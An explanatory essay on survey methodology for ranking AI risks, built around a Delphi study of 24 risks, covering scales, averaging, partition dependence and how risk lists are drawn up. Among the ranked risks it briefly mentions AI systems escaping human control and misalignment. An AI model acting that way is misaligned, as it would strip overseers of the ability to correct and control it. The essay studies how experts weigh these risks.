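# How rating scales and aggregation rules shape which AI risks a group puts first

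## How a group's judgements become a ranking of AI risks

AI risk prioritisation is the practice of ranking the possible harms of artificial intelligence so that people with limited money and time can decide what to deal with first. Some of these harms, such as deepfake fraud and discriminatory decisions, already occur daily, while others, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control, have no precedent. Accident statistics are sparse for many of these harms and don't exist for the worst ones, so any ranking has to rely on people's judgement. The panel is the group of people asked, who may be specialists, forecasters or members of the public. The aggregation rule combines their answers into a single group answer.

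Research funding, regulation and company attention all depend on how groups rank AI risks. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, ranked areas of technical safety research to help funders decide where another $10 million would do most good. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 practitioners, mostly current or former US officials of the kind who write threat assessments and policy, and 72% put adversarial misuse of AI among their top three threats. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, from July 2026, foreign policy experts' top concerns included labour market disruption, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments that should oversee them. The two panels answered different questions,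 one about threats to the United States and the other about the global order in 2035, so their lists can differ without either being wrong. Companies also have to choose which risks to address, and Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that organisations must triage because their resources are finite.

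### The steps, and what drops out at each

In most exercises, organisers draw up a list of risks, choose a question and a scale, and collect answers. Some then show members each other's answers and let them revise. Finally, the organisers combine the answers and publish a ranking. Every step loses some information. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues is a good example because they documented their choices. They ranked research areas instead of risks, but the steps are the same.

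The survey listed 105 research areas, drawn from the literature and the advice of about 15 specialists. It included only technical work, so a respondent who thought research on law and policy mattered most could say so in a comment box but could not give it a score.

Respondents rated how far they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The five options ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Someone who expected the work to prevent an accident with 200 deaths and someone who expected it to prevent human extinction could both tick "strongly agree", and their answers would look the same. The time horizon in a question matters as much as the scale. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), adverse outcomes of AI ranked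 30th of 33 risks over two years and 5th over ten, with both rankings based on the same survey of over 1,300 leaders and experts.

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part. They encouraged respondents to rate only areas they knew, which makes the scores better informed but sparse. Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first based on three ratings of importance and four of tractability (how much progress $10 million over two years would buy).

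Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which 272 experts saw anonymous summaries of the panel's answers and could revise their own. Revision can clear up misunderstandings, but it also overwrites members' independent judgements unless the organisers keep the first-round answers.

Combining the answers probably loses the most information. O'Brien and colleagues averaged each area's importance and tractability ratings separately, then multiplied the two averages into a "promise" score, which for the leading area was 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. If one of its three importance ratings had been a 4 instead of a 5, the score would have been 4.67 × 4.25 = 19.8 and the area would have come third. Readers can't see this sensitivity from the rank alone, though O'Brien and colleagues print the number of ratings beside each score and call the results directional. Averaging also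 hides disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two 3s.

They could have used other rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as any function that assigns a group decision to every possible combination of individual votes. Its formula gives 6,561 possible rules for three voters choosing between two options, with ties allowed as an outcome. Some groups use a prediction market instead of averaging. People trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and they read the price as the event's probability.

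The write-up can lose still more information. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reported this as "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". Most readers will take that to mean that a third of the panel expected it, and the wording leaves out how widely the answers varied.

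Rankings reflect more than the method used to produce them. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, designed a procedure to make comparisons easier and more consistent. Specialists define the risks, pick the attributes that matter and write a standard summary sheet on each risk, and lay or other groups then rank the risks from the sheets. Their test case was a fictitious middle school with 22 health and safety risks. Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, had 218 risk managers rank the school's risks both as wholes and by their separate attributes. The two procedures gave reasonably consistent rankings, for individuals and for groups. I expect less agreement for AI, because a summary sheet on school injuries can draw on accident records, while there is much less to write about loss of control.

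### Scales, averages and odds

Whether it makes sense to average a set of answers depends on the type of scale used. The psychologist Stevens set out the standard classification of scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946).

An ordinal scale puts levels in order but doesn't fix the distance between them. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral but the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. "Minor, severe, catastrophic" is an ordinal scale. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps and an arbitrary zero. The step from 10° to 20° equals the step from 20° to 30°, but 20° is not twice as hot as 10°, since the ratio changes when both are converted to Fahrenheit (68° and 50°). A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has equal steps and a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one amount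 is twice another. Counts of deaths and sums of money are on ratio scales.

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. Suppose five members put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 40%. The mean is 50 / 5 = 10%, which is higher than four of the five answers. The median is 3%, and it would still be 3% if the most worried member had answered 5% instead of 40%.

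Stevens held that the median suits ordinal data and that the mean needs at least an interval scale. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates his reasoning with length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion should not depend on which one the measurer used. On an ordinal scale, any numbering that keeps the order is equally legitimate. Suppose three members rate two risks on a severity scale with levels numbered 1 to 5. Risk A gets 3, 3 and 3, and risk B gets 1, 2 and 5, so A has the higher mean, 3 against 2.67. If the top level is numbered 10 instead of 5, the order of the levels stays the same, but B now has the higher mean, 4.33 against 3. The medians are 3 for A and 2 for B under both numberings.

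The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that users of the classification ignore long-standing criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that means of ordinal scores often lead to fruitful results and saw no good purpose in outlawing them. It seems best to use the classification as a check, by renumbering the levels to see whether the ranking stays the same. The promise score of O'Brien and colleagues is worth checking this way because multiplying two ratings presupposes a true zero, which agreement boxes lack. Numbering the boxes 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 changes all the scores, but the top five areas keep the same order.

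Probability and odds are two ways of expressing the same belief. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or 1 to 4, and those odds convert back to a probability of 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.20. Odds make differences between small probabilities easier to see. An increase of one percentage point roughly doubles the odds when the probability starts at 1%, but raises them by only 4% when it starts at 50%. Using odds therefore makes a real difference to the combined answer when a panel disagrees about small chances of very large disasters.

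### Four things "priority" can mean

A panel can settle its scale and its aggregation rule and still be unclear about what it is ranking. Calling a risk a priority may mean that the harm is likely, that it would be severe if it happened, that the expected harm (its probability multiplied by its size) is high, or that extra effort on the risk would do a lot of good. All the figures in this table are invented.

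| Risk | Chance in five years | Damage if it happens | Expected damage | Fall in expected damage from an extra $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud | 90% | $20 billion | $18 billion | $0.2 billion |
| AI-designed pandemic | 1% | $5,000 billion | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Attack on power grids | 20% | $400 billion | $80 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Faulty diagnostic software | 30% | $10 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |

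Fraud is the most likely risk, the pandemic is the most severe, and the grid attack has the largest expected damage. The diagnostic software ranks last on both severity and expected damage, but the next $10 million is best spent on it because, in this example, cheap testing cuts its probability from 30% to 15%.

The textbook way to rank risks is by expected harm, which is impact weighted by likelihood. According to Saeri and colleagues' summary, the risk-management standard ISO 31000 advises this. But ranking by expected harm treats a 1% chance of losing $5,000 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $50 billion, and people who care especially about irrecoverable disasters have reason to reject this method.

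In real rankings, the danger of a risk and the usefulness of working on it can differ. O'Brien and colleagues found eight research areas that respondents rated as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years, including supply-chain integrity and methods for drawing out what a model knows but does not state. They recommend larger and longer programmes for this kind of work, so a richer funder could sensibly use a different order. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which presents a 2026 paper written with the research organisation RAND, has separate top tens for importance and cost-effectiveness. Many of the most important items were also among the hardest to carry out.

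Confusion between the meanings can also make a panel look inconsistent when it is not. In the national security survey, 87% of respondents thought AI can infer sensitive information from open or commercially available sources, but only 6% ranked this among the top three threats. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the mismatch may come partly from a lack of technical expertise. Respondents could also believe that the capability is real and that three other threats would do more damage.

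### Estimating facts and expressing values

*Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) starts from an old dispute about whether people want the outcomes of group decisions to be right or to be fair. For a ranking of AI risks, the answer depends on the panel's task.

Sometimes a panel judging AI risks is estimating a fact, such as whether an AI-assisted cyberattack will kill more than 1,000 people by 2030. Somebody can check the answer in 2030, so the panel is judged on accuracy. The classic argument for asking many people is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, and members err independently, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. In List and Goodin's calculations, 51 people who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct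 majority about 93% of the time. If each is right 51% of the time, the figure is only 56%. If each is wrong more often than right, a larger panel does worse. Independence is also doubtful for AI specialists, who read many of the same papers.

At other times the panel is expressing values, as when it judges how many deaths would be as bad as the end of free elections in a country. No later event can show that its answer was wrong, so the test is whether the procedure was fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when votes change. Accuracy and fairness therefore both favour majority rule when there are two options. List and Goodin point out that this agreement ends with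 three or more options, and lists of AI risks have dozens.

Most of these rankings mix estimates with values. A severity score for loss of privacy combines a forecast of how much privacy people will lose with a judgement of how bad that loss is compared with, say, financial loss. In their own data, Saeri and colleagues see disagreement about who is vulnerable as largely factual and disagreement about who is responsible as largely about values.

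Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents separately for their probability of an AI-caused catastrophe and the level of risk they would accept. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the probability at or above their own limit. With both answers, an analyst can tell whether two members disagree about the danger or about how much danger is tolerable. A single rating of "concern" from 1 to 5 could give the same score to a member who expects little harm but tolerates none and a member who expects a lot and tolerates most of it. The distinction also matters for choosing the panel, because a good forecasting record is a reason to give someone's probabilities more weight but gives them no extra authority over how much risk other people should bear.

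## One expert panel and its different rankings of 24 AI risks

When two panels rank AI risks differently, they usually also differ in their members, their list of risks and the question they answered, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues helps because one panel answered several questions about the same 24 risks. The researchers work at the University of Queensland and MIT's FutureTech research group. Their data give at least four rankings. They publicised the top five from one ranking, but two of those risks fall out of the top five in two of the others.

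### How the study worked

The panel had 272 members from 37 countries. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. The researchers emailed people from their own database, asked members to nominate colleagues, used their professional networks and opened a public form for volunteers. They could track responses only for the first two routes. Of the 826 people they invited through those, 163 (20%) completed the survey. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. Nine members worked at frontier AI companies and twelve in government. The paper has 188 co-authors because many panel members later became co-authors.

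The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people finished all three.

Members said which of the 24 risks they had expertise in and rated severity only for those. For each one, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how likely each level was to occur between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If a risk could cause several types of harm, MIT FutureTech told members to use the highest level that applied.

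They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed organisations and governments would carry on as now, without adding measures specific to AI. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumed the same groups would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In a separate question, members considered all 24 risks, including those outside their expertise, and picked up to three that concerned them most.

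### The rankings side by side

The publicised ranking uses mean severity, which numbers the severity levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and averages them, weighting each by its probability. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk has a 20% probability of being negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. Multiplying each level's number by its probability gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to a mean severity of 2.55.

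A second ranking uses only the points on "catastrophic" under business as usual, a third uses the same points under mitigation, and a fourth counts how many members named each risk as a top concern. The table shows the five publicised risks and two others that rank high on some measures.

| Risk | Members claiming expertise | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations | Named as a top-three concern |
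|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | outside first five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7%† | outside first five |
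| Misalignment | 125 | outside first five | about 17% | 9% | 18%† |
| Environmental harm | 34 | outside first five | 17%† | 12% | outside first five |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that make mass harm easier, whoever or whatever causes it. "Competitive dynamics" is a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Misalignment" is AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

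The figures marked † come from PPC Land, a trade news site that seems to have read them off the study's charts. They warrant some caution because the same article wrongly names fraud as the panel's top concern. The 17% for misalignment is inferred from Saeri and colleagues' report that mitigation lowered it by 8 points to 9%. Allowing for rounding, it must have started between 16% and 18%. Readers can check the exact value in the study's public data.

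Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation are at or near the top on every measure, which is probably the most solid result in the study. The order of the top five by mean severity means very little. The first three are tied at 3.49, and MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), lists weapons second, while the paper's abstract lists competitive dynamics second. If four of the 71 people who rated false information had put all their points one level higher, its mean would have matched that of the first three.

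### How the same answers produce two orders

The publicised top five includes false information but not misalignment, although the panel gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe. The two rankings differ only in how they summarise the same answers, and no member contradicted themselves.

The invented figures below show how this can happen. Risk A's mean and chance of catastrophe roughly match those published for false information, and risk B's chance of catastrophe is the one inferred for misalignment.

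| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 3% | 12% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 3.44 |
| Risk B | 10% | 18% | 28% | 27% | 17% | 3.23 |

Risk B is more likely to end in catastrophe, but it is also more likely to cause little harm, which lowers its mean. Moving ten percentage points of probability from negligible to minor raises the mean by 0.1, the same as moving ten from severe to catastrophic. A group that mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes would rank B first, while a group that wants to know which risk is most likely to cause substantial harm or worse would rank A first (85% against 72%).

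Members' written comments on misalignment fit the pattern of risk B. Some thought the risk implausible with current types of AI system, while others thought it unlikely but potentially catastrophic very quickly if it occurred. Fewer members probably rated false information near the bottom of the scale, since AI systems already spread it.

False information would rank much lower by chance of catastrophe. It would be eighth at best, below the four other publicised risks, misalignment, environmental harm and governance failure (at about 14%). Readers of the study's website may see this ranking before the one by mean severity. The severity chart in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* sorts risks by their share of "catastrophic" unless the user chooses to sort by mean severity. The initiative's main summary on the same site, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*,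 includes the top five by mean severity in its headline findings.

The gap of about 4 points between misalignment and false information may be due to chance. Saeri and colleagues calculated their 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the panel's own answers and recording how much the average moves. If the interval for misalignment is about as wide as the one for dangerous capabilities, which had nearly as many raters, then chance alone would typically move this gap by about 3.4 points, and a different sample of similar experts might well have reversed it. The 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is much harder to attribute to chance. Yet mean severity, the publicised measure, separates those two risks by only 0.05, so it barely shows the best-supported difference among the top five.

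### What changes under mitigation

Under pragmatic mitigations, five risks still have a chance of catastrophe above 10%. Three are at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two are at 11% (power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment). Environmental harm and inequality replace competitive dynamics and false information in the top five. Misalignment is just below that threshold, at 9%.

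The same people rated both scenarios, so a change of raters can't explain the fall in any risk's severity. The fall is also too consistent to be chance, since statistical tests found a clear drop for all 24 risks. Mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53, depending on the risk. That 0.17 spread is more than three times the gap between first and fifth place under business as usual, so mitigation could easily change the order by mean severity too.

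It is less clear why some risks fell further than others. Saeri and colleagues suggest that members may think those risks are easier to reduce, that mitigation may already be under way, or that those risks may have started higher and so had further to fall. They say their design can't separate these explanations.

The third explanation can't be complete. Competitive dynamics and environmental harm both started at about 17%, but competitive dynamics fell to 7% and environmental harm to 12%. Members may have reasoned that governments can restrain a race between companies with rules, but that data centres will keep using energy regardless. One member wrote that heavy infrastructure and large models would continue to consume energy and put pressure on resources.

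However, only 34 members claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk, compared with 163 for the lack of transparency of AI systems. If those 34 disagreed about as much as the raters of the five leading risks did, the 95% interval around environmental harm's starting figure of 17% would extend 7 to 10 percentage points either way. Its place in the first five under mitigation is therefore weak evidence that it is harder to reduce than misalignment, which 125 people rated.

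The scenario was also vague. The researchers deliberately kept the description short, because naming a level of effort, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored members on a number that meant little to them. They acknowledge that members may therefore have imagined quite different policies. A member who pictured strict licensing of AI developers was in effect answering a different question from one who pictured voluntary guidelines.

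### Picking three concerns

The top-concerns question produced yet another order. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%, disinformation and influence with 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities with 21.6% each. (Loss of consensus reality means that people no longer share a common picture of the facts, because AI feeds them content that suits their existing beliefs.)

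Saeri and colleagues considered asking for a full ranking but had experts choose three risks instead. Ordering 24 risks is hard, and people tend to fill in the lower places carelessly. Choosing three is also closer to what decision-makers do when they triage, and the six people who tested the survey found it artificial to rank beyond the first few.

These are good reasons, but the method discards information. Each member's three picks count equally, and a risk that every member considered the fourth most worrying would score zero. The method is better at finding risks that some people feel strongly about than risks that nearly everyone considers fairly important.

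The scores are also close together. If members had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been picked by 12.5% of the panel. The top risk was picked by little more than twice that share, and nearly three quarters of the panel left it out. Saeri and colleagues describe the result as dispersion rather than consensus.

They also say that all 272 members answered this question, but 21.6% of 272 is 58.75 people, which isn't a whole number. The percentages do fit 57, 50, 47, 46 and 46 people out of 213, which suggests that the figures come from members who stayed to the last round. With those counts, 11 people separate first place from fifth. A new sample of similar experts would typically change the gap between two of these risks by about ten people, so the order within these five could easily be due to chance.

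### Separating the question from the raters

Comparing top concerns with severity is harder than comparing the two severity measures, because both the question and the people answering it differ. The clearest case is overreliance and unsafe use (people trusting AI too much or becoming dependent on it), which ranked eighth among top concerns and twentieth by severity. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the twelve-place gap, although a small difference in score can shift a risk several places in the middle of a list.

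Saeri and colleagues suggest two reasons for such gaps. When people choose among risks outside their own field, they may pick whatever comes to mind easily. Members may also care about harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The second reason looks strong for overreliance, because its definition includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, and none of the ten types of harm on the scale covers these directly.

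With members' individual answers, an analyst could check how often the 111 people who claimed expertise in overreliance named it as a top concern. If they did so about as often as everyone else, a difference in who answered each question can't be the explanation, because the same specialists would be rating its severity low and still choosing it as a top concern. If mostly non-specialists chose it, salience would be the better explanation.

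Competitive dynamics shows the opposite pattern. It tied for first by mean severity but was not among the top five concerns. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A panel member rating its severity could reasonably include every accident and attack that a race makes more likely, but with only three picks, the same member might prefer to name the attack itself. The difference in rank would then come from the question. It could also come from the raters, since only 68 people claimed expertise in competitive dynamics and they may see more danger in it than the rest of the panel does.

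The top-concerns question, as quoted in the paper, also doesn't specify a scenario. Members who expected governments to act could have taken that into account when choosing their three risks, so it isn't clear whether to compare their choices with the business-as-usual ranking or the mitigated one.

Letting members decide which risks to rate can change the order even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose a panel of 100 people includes 30 specialists in risk A and 30 different specialists in risk B. Specialists in A rate its severity 3.6, and the other 70 members would rate it 3.0. Specialists in B rate its severity 3.4, and the others would rate it 3.3. If only specialists rate each risk, A comes first, 3.6 to 3.4. If everyone rates both, B comes first, with an average of 3.33 to A's 3.18.

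The specialists may be right. Saeri and colleagues chose this design because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. But they also warn that members may feel especially concerned about their own fields, and people who worry about a risk are presumably more likely to become experts in it. This bias could distort the ranking unless it raised every score equally, which there is no particular reason to expect. A future study could measure the bias by having a random subset of members rate all 24 risks.

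### Limits on the probabilities themselves

Some of the limitations that Saeri and colleagues list affect the size of the probabilities more than their order. The panel members specialize in AI risk and, unlike superforecasters, have no record of accurate forecasting. Earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

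The study's best-known finding is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues treat 10% as a reference point for comparing risks and note that small changes to the definitions of the levels could move some risks across it. The probabilities also overlap, because one AI-assisted attack could count under several headings, and MIT Sloan's press release warns against adding them up, which would give at least 180% for these 18 risks alone.

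It is also unclear what counts as harm from AI. Slattery (2026) announced the study in a forum post, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, where a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. Grilo suggested that if they would not change much, AI may simply have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. One panel member similarly asked in a written comment whether the survey meant the total harm or the difference from a world without AI.

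This could affect the ranking as well as the totals. Inequality and environmental damage would be large problems even without AI, so a member who counts all the harm in which AI plays a part will score them much higher than one who counts only the harm AI adds. Misalignment would not exist without AI, so both members would score it the same. Some of the rise of environmental harm and inequality into the top five under mitigation might therefore come from members counting harm that AI policy could never have removed. Asking members for the chance of each catastrophe with and without further AI development would show how much of the rise came from this.

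Finally, Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost. They say their ranking rests on perceived danger and leaves out how tractable each risk is. Burnham's headline calls these the "most urgent" risks, which is a stronger claim than any of the four rankings can support.

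## Drawing up the list of risks

All four rankings from the study by Saeri and colleagues cover the same 24 risks, and a different list could have changed every ranking. Whoever draws up a list decides which dangers count as one item, which count as several and which are left out. This affects the probabilities people give, because they tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. It also affects votes, because people who share a worry can vote for different versions of it. Splitting a danger into three therefore tends to raise the total probability people give it, but can lower each part's rank in a vote.

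### The pull of an even split

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its seven branches included the battery, the fuel system, the ignition, vandalism and "all other problems". People estimated how many out of 100 failed starts each branch would account for, and those who saw the full tree put about 8 under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. To allow fully for the missing causes, they should have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there. Experienced mechanics also allowed too little for missing causes.

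Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. Adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, made little difference. This suggests that three dangers grouped into one item will seem less important than if each had its own item, even if the item's description names all three.

Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), call the general tendency partition dependence. They think people start by giving every category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found the bias both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. It was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

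Researchers disagree about what causes this bias. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) attributes much of it to availability, meaning that people don't think of causes they can't see on the page. Fox and Clemen argue that neither availability nor confusion over what the categories mean can fully explain the bias. If they are right, reminding a panel of what the list leaves out will only partly help.

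The wording of a question can suggest a set of categories. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may think of two possibilities, yes and no, while people asked which day will be the hottest may think of seven. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) summarises experiments from 2003 in which Fox and Rottenstreich compared the two wordings. In one, 49% of people given the "which one" wording gave the even-split answer, compared with 19% of those given the yes-or-no wording. In another, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job candidate's chance of success. Their median estimate was 40% with the yes-or-no wording and 23% with the "which one" wording. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed the effect on stated probabilities, though it was weaker.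 They found no consistent effect on which bets people chose, so the evidence that wording affects judgements is stronger than the evidence that it affects decisions.

A simple model, similar to the one in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, treats a stated probability as a blend of the person's real belief and an even split:

stated probability = w × belief + (1 − w) × 1/n

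Here n is the number of categories and w is the weight on the person's own belief. Suppose a member thinks there is a 20% chance that the next major AI disaster will involve weapons, and w is 0.7. If weapons are one of four categories, the member answers 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 25% = 21.5%. If the organisers split weapons into three categories, making six in total, the member's three weapons answers add up to 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% = 29%.

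Partition dependence, the pull toward an even split over the listed options, applies to the severity question, where members spread 100 points over five levels of harm. It doesn't apply directly to the list of 24 risks, because they aren't alternatives whose probabilities must add up to 100%. An even split over the five levels gives catastrophe 20%. A member who saw no chance of catastrophe but gave a quarter of the weight to the even split would answer 5%. In the panel's averages, no risk had less than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even in the scenario with mitigations. Partition dependence could explain this, but so could a minority of very worried members.

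If the pull is equally strong for every risk, it moves the scores closer together without changing their order. The order can change if members know some risks better than others. Suppose they believe that a familiar risk has a 12% chance of catastrophe and an unfamiliar one 8%. If w is 0.9 for the familiar risk and 0.5 for the unfamiliar one, they would state 12.8% and 14%, so the unfamiliar risk would rank higher even though they believe it is less dangerous.

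### How splitting an item splits its votes

Suppose 100 members each name the AI risk they care about most. Misuse gets 45 votes, power concentration 30 and misalignment 25. The organisers then replace misuse with three more specific items, and the 45 members divide evenly among them.

| One misuse item | Votes | Three misuse items | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 45 | Power concentration | 30 |
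| Power concentration | 30 | Misalignment | 25 |
| Misalignment | 25 | Cyberattacks | 15 |
| | | Biological weapons | 15 |
| | | Autonomous weapons | 15 |

Nobody has changed their mind, but misuse has gone from first place to a three-way tie for last. A reader who sees only the second list would conclude that the panel cares more about power concentration than about misuse, although 1.5 times as many members put some form of misuse first.

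Letting members pick three risks makes the effect harder to predict. The 45 members might each use one pick on the kind of misuse they fear most, which gives each item 15 votes. They might instead use all three picks on misuse, which gives each item 45. The published totals don't show which of these happened.

Separate severity ratings favor broad items in another way, because a broad item covers more routes to disaster. Suppose the chances of catastrophe are 8% for cyberattacks, 9% for biological weapons and 6% for autonomous weapons, and the three are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.92 × 0.91 × 0.94, or about 21%. These figures are invented, but the Delphi panel gave its combined weapons item almost exactly that score, which was among the highest. Of the panel's 24 risks, 18 scored 10% or more, so three separate items with scores like these would all have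 ranked near the bottom.

### Where the 24 risks came from

Saeri and colleagues took their list from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. They considered the categories used by NIST and the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act, but found them too narrow, too tied to particular regulations or at the wrong level of detail. Using a widely cited list also kept them from inventing categories to suit their own views. But the repository organises what people have written about AI risk, so a subject can fill several categories because a lot has been written about it, even if it is no more dangerous than others.

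The list puts cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one item, but divides information harms into three. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the weapons item covers both national weapons programmes and lone actors misusing off-the-shelf tools. Of the information items, "false information" covers falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently, "disinformation and influence" covers deliberate campaigns, along with surveillance and censorship, and the third is loss of consensus reality.

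Some items also overlap. The paper's supplement says the categories were designed to be mutually exclusive, but a footnote in the main text says the repository lists each risk under its most relevant heading without treating the headings as exclusive. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Other items are arguably causes of harm more than harms themselves. One panel member gave lack of transparency a low score because the risks that follow from it already captured its consequences, and another called multi-agent risks (those arising when AI systems interact) a catalyst for other risks.

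### Would information harms have come first?

Members picked weapons and cyberattacks most often as top concerns, but two of the three information risks, disinformation and loss of consensus reality, were also in the top five. Each member could pick three risks, so the combined share for these two, 43.7% against 26.8% for weapons, double-counts anyone who picked both.

Of the 213 people, probably 57 picked weapons, 47 picked disinformation and 46 picked loss of consensus reality. Between 47 and 93 people would then have picked at least one of the two information risks, depending on how many picked both. A merged information item would have beaten weapons if fewer than 36 people picked both, and only about 10 would have done so if the two choices were unrelated. The merged item would therefore probably have come first, and including false information could only have raised its count.

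Panelists might also have answered differently if they had seen a merged item. Someone who picked two information risks could have given the spare pick to weapons. If 10 people had done so, and false information is left aside, weapons would have risen to at most 67, still behind information at 83.

However, merging only the information items would be unfair. If weapons and dangerous capabilities were also merged, between 57 and 103 people would have picked the combined item, and the published shares aren't enough to determine which merged item would lead.

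The study's open data could settle this if they include each member's picks. An analyst would count the members who picked at least one of the three information risks, then do the same for weapons and dangerous capabilities. Bootstrapping would then show whether the gap was larger than chance would explain.

MIT's *Delphi findings* describes a partial substitute on the project's website, a severity chart that can group the risks by domain or show only domain averages. But grouping by domain doesn't bring all three information risks together, because disinformation belongs to the "malicious actors" domain and the other two to "misinformation". An average is also the wrong way to merge dangers, because it is usually lower than the chance of the most likely catastrophe, and the chance that at least one of several catastrophes happens can't be.

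### AI welfare, the item that didn't fit the scale

One of the 24 items was AI welfare and rights, which concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient. The severity scale had a column for each of ten types of harm, but none covered harm to an AI system. Members were instructed to use the column on human and civil rights, adjusting it where appropriate, and they said in their comments that they found this difficult.

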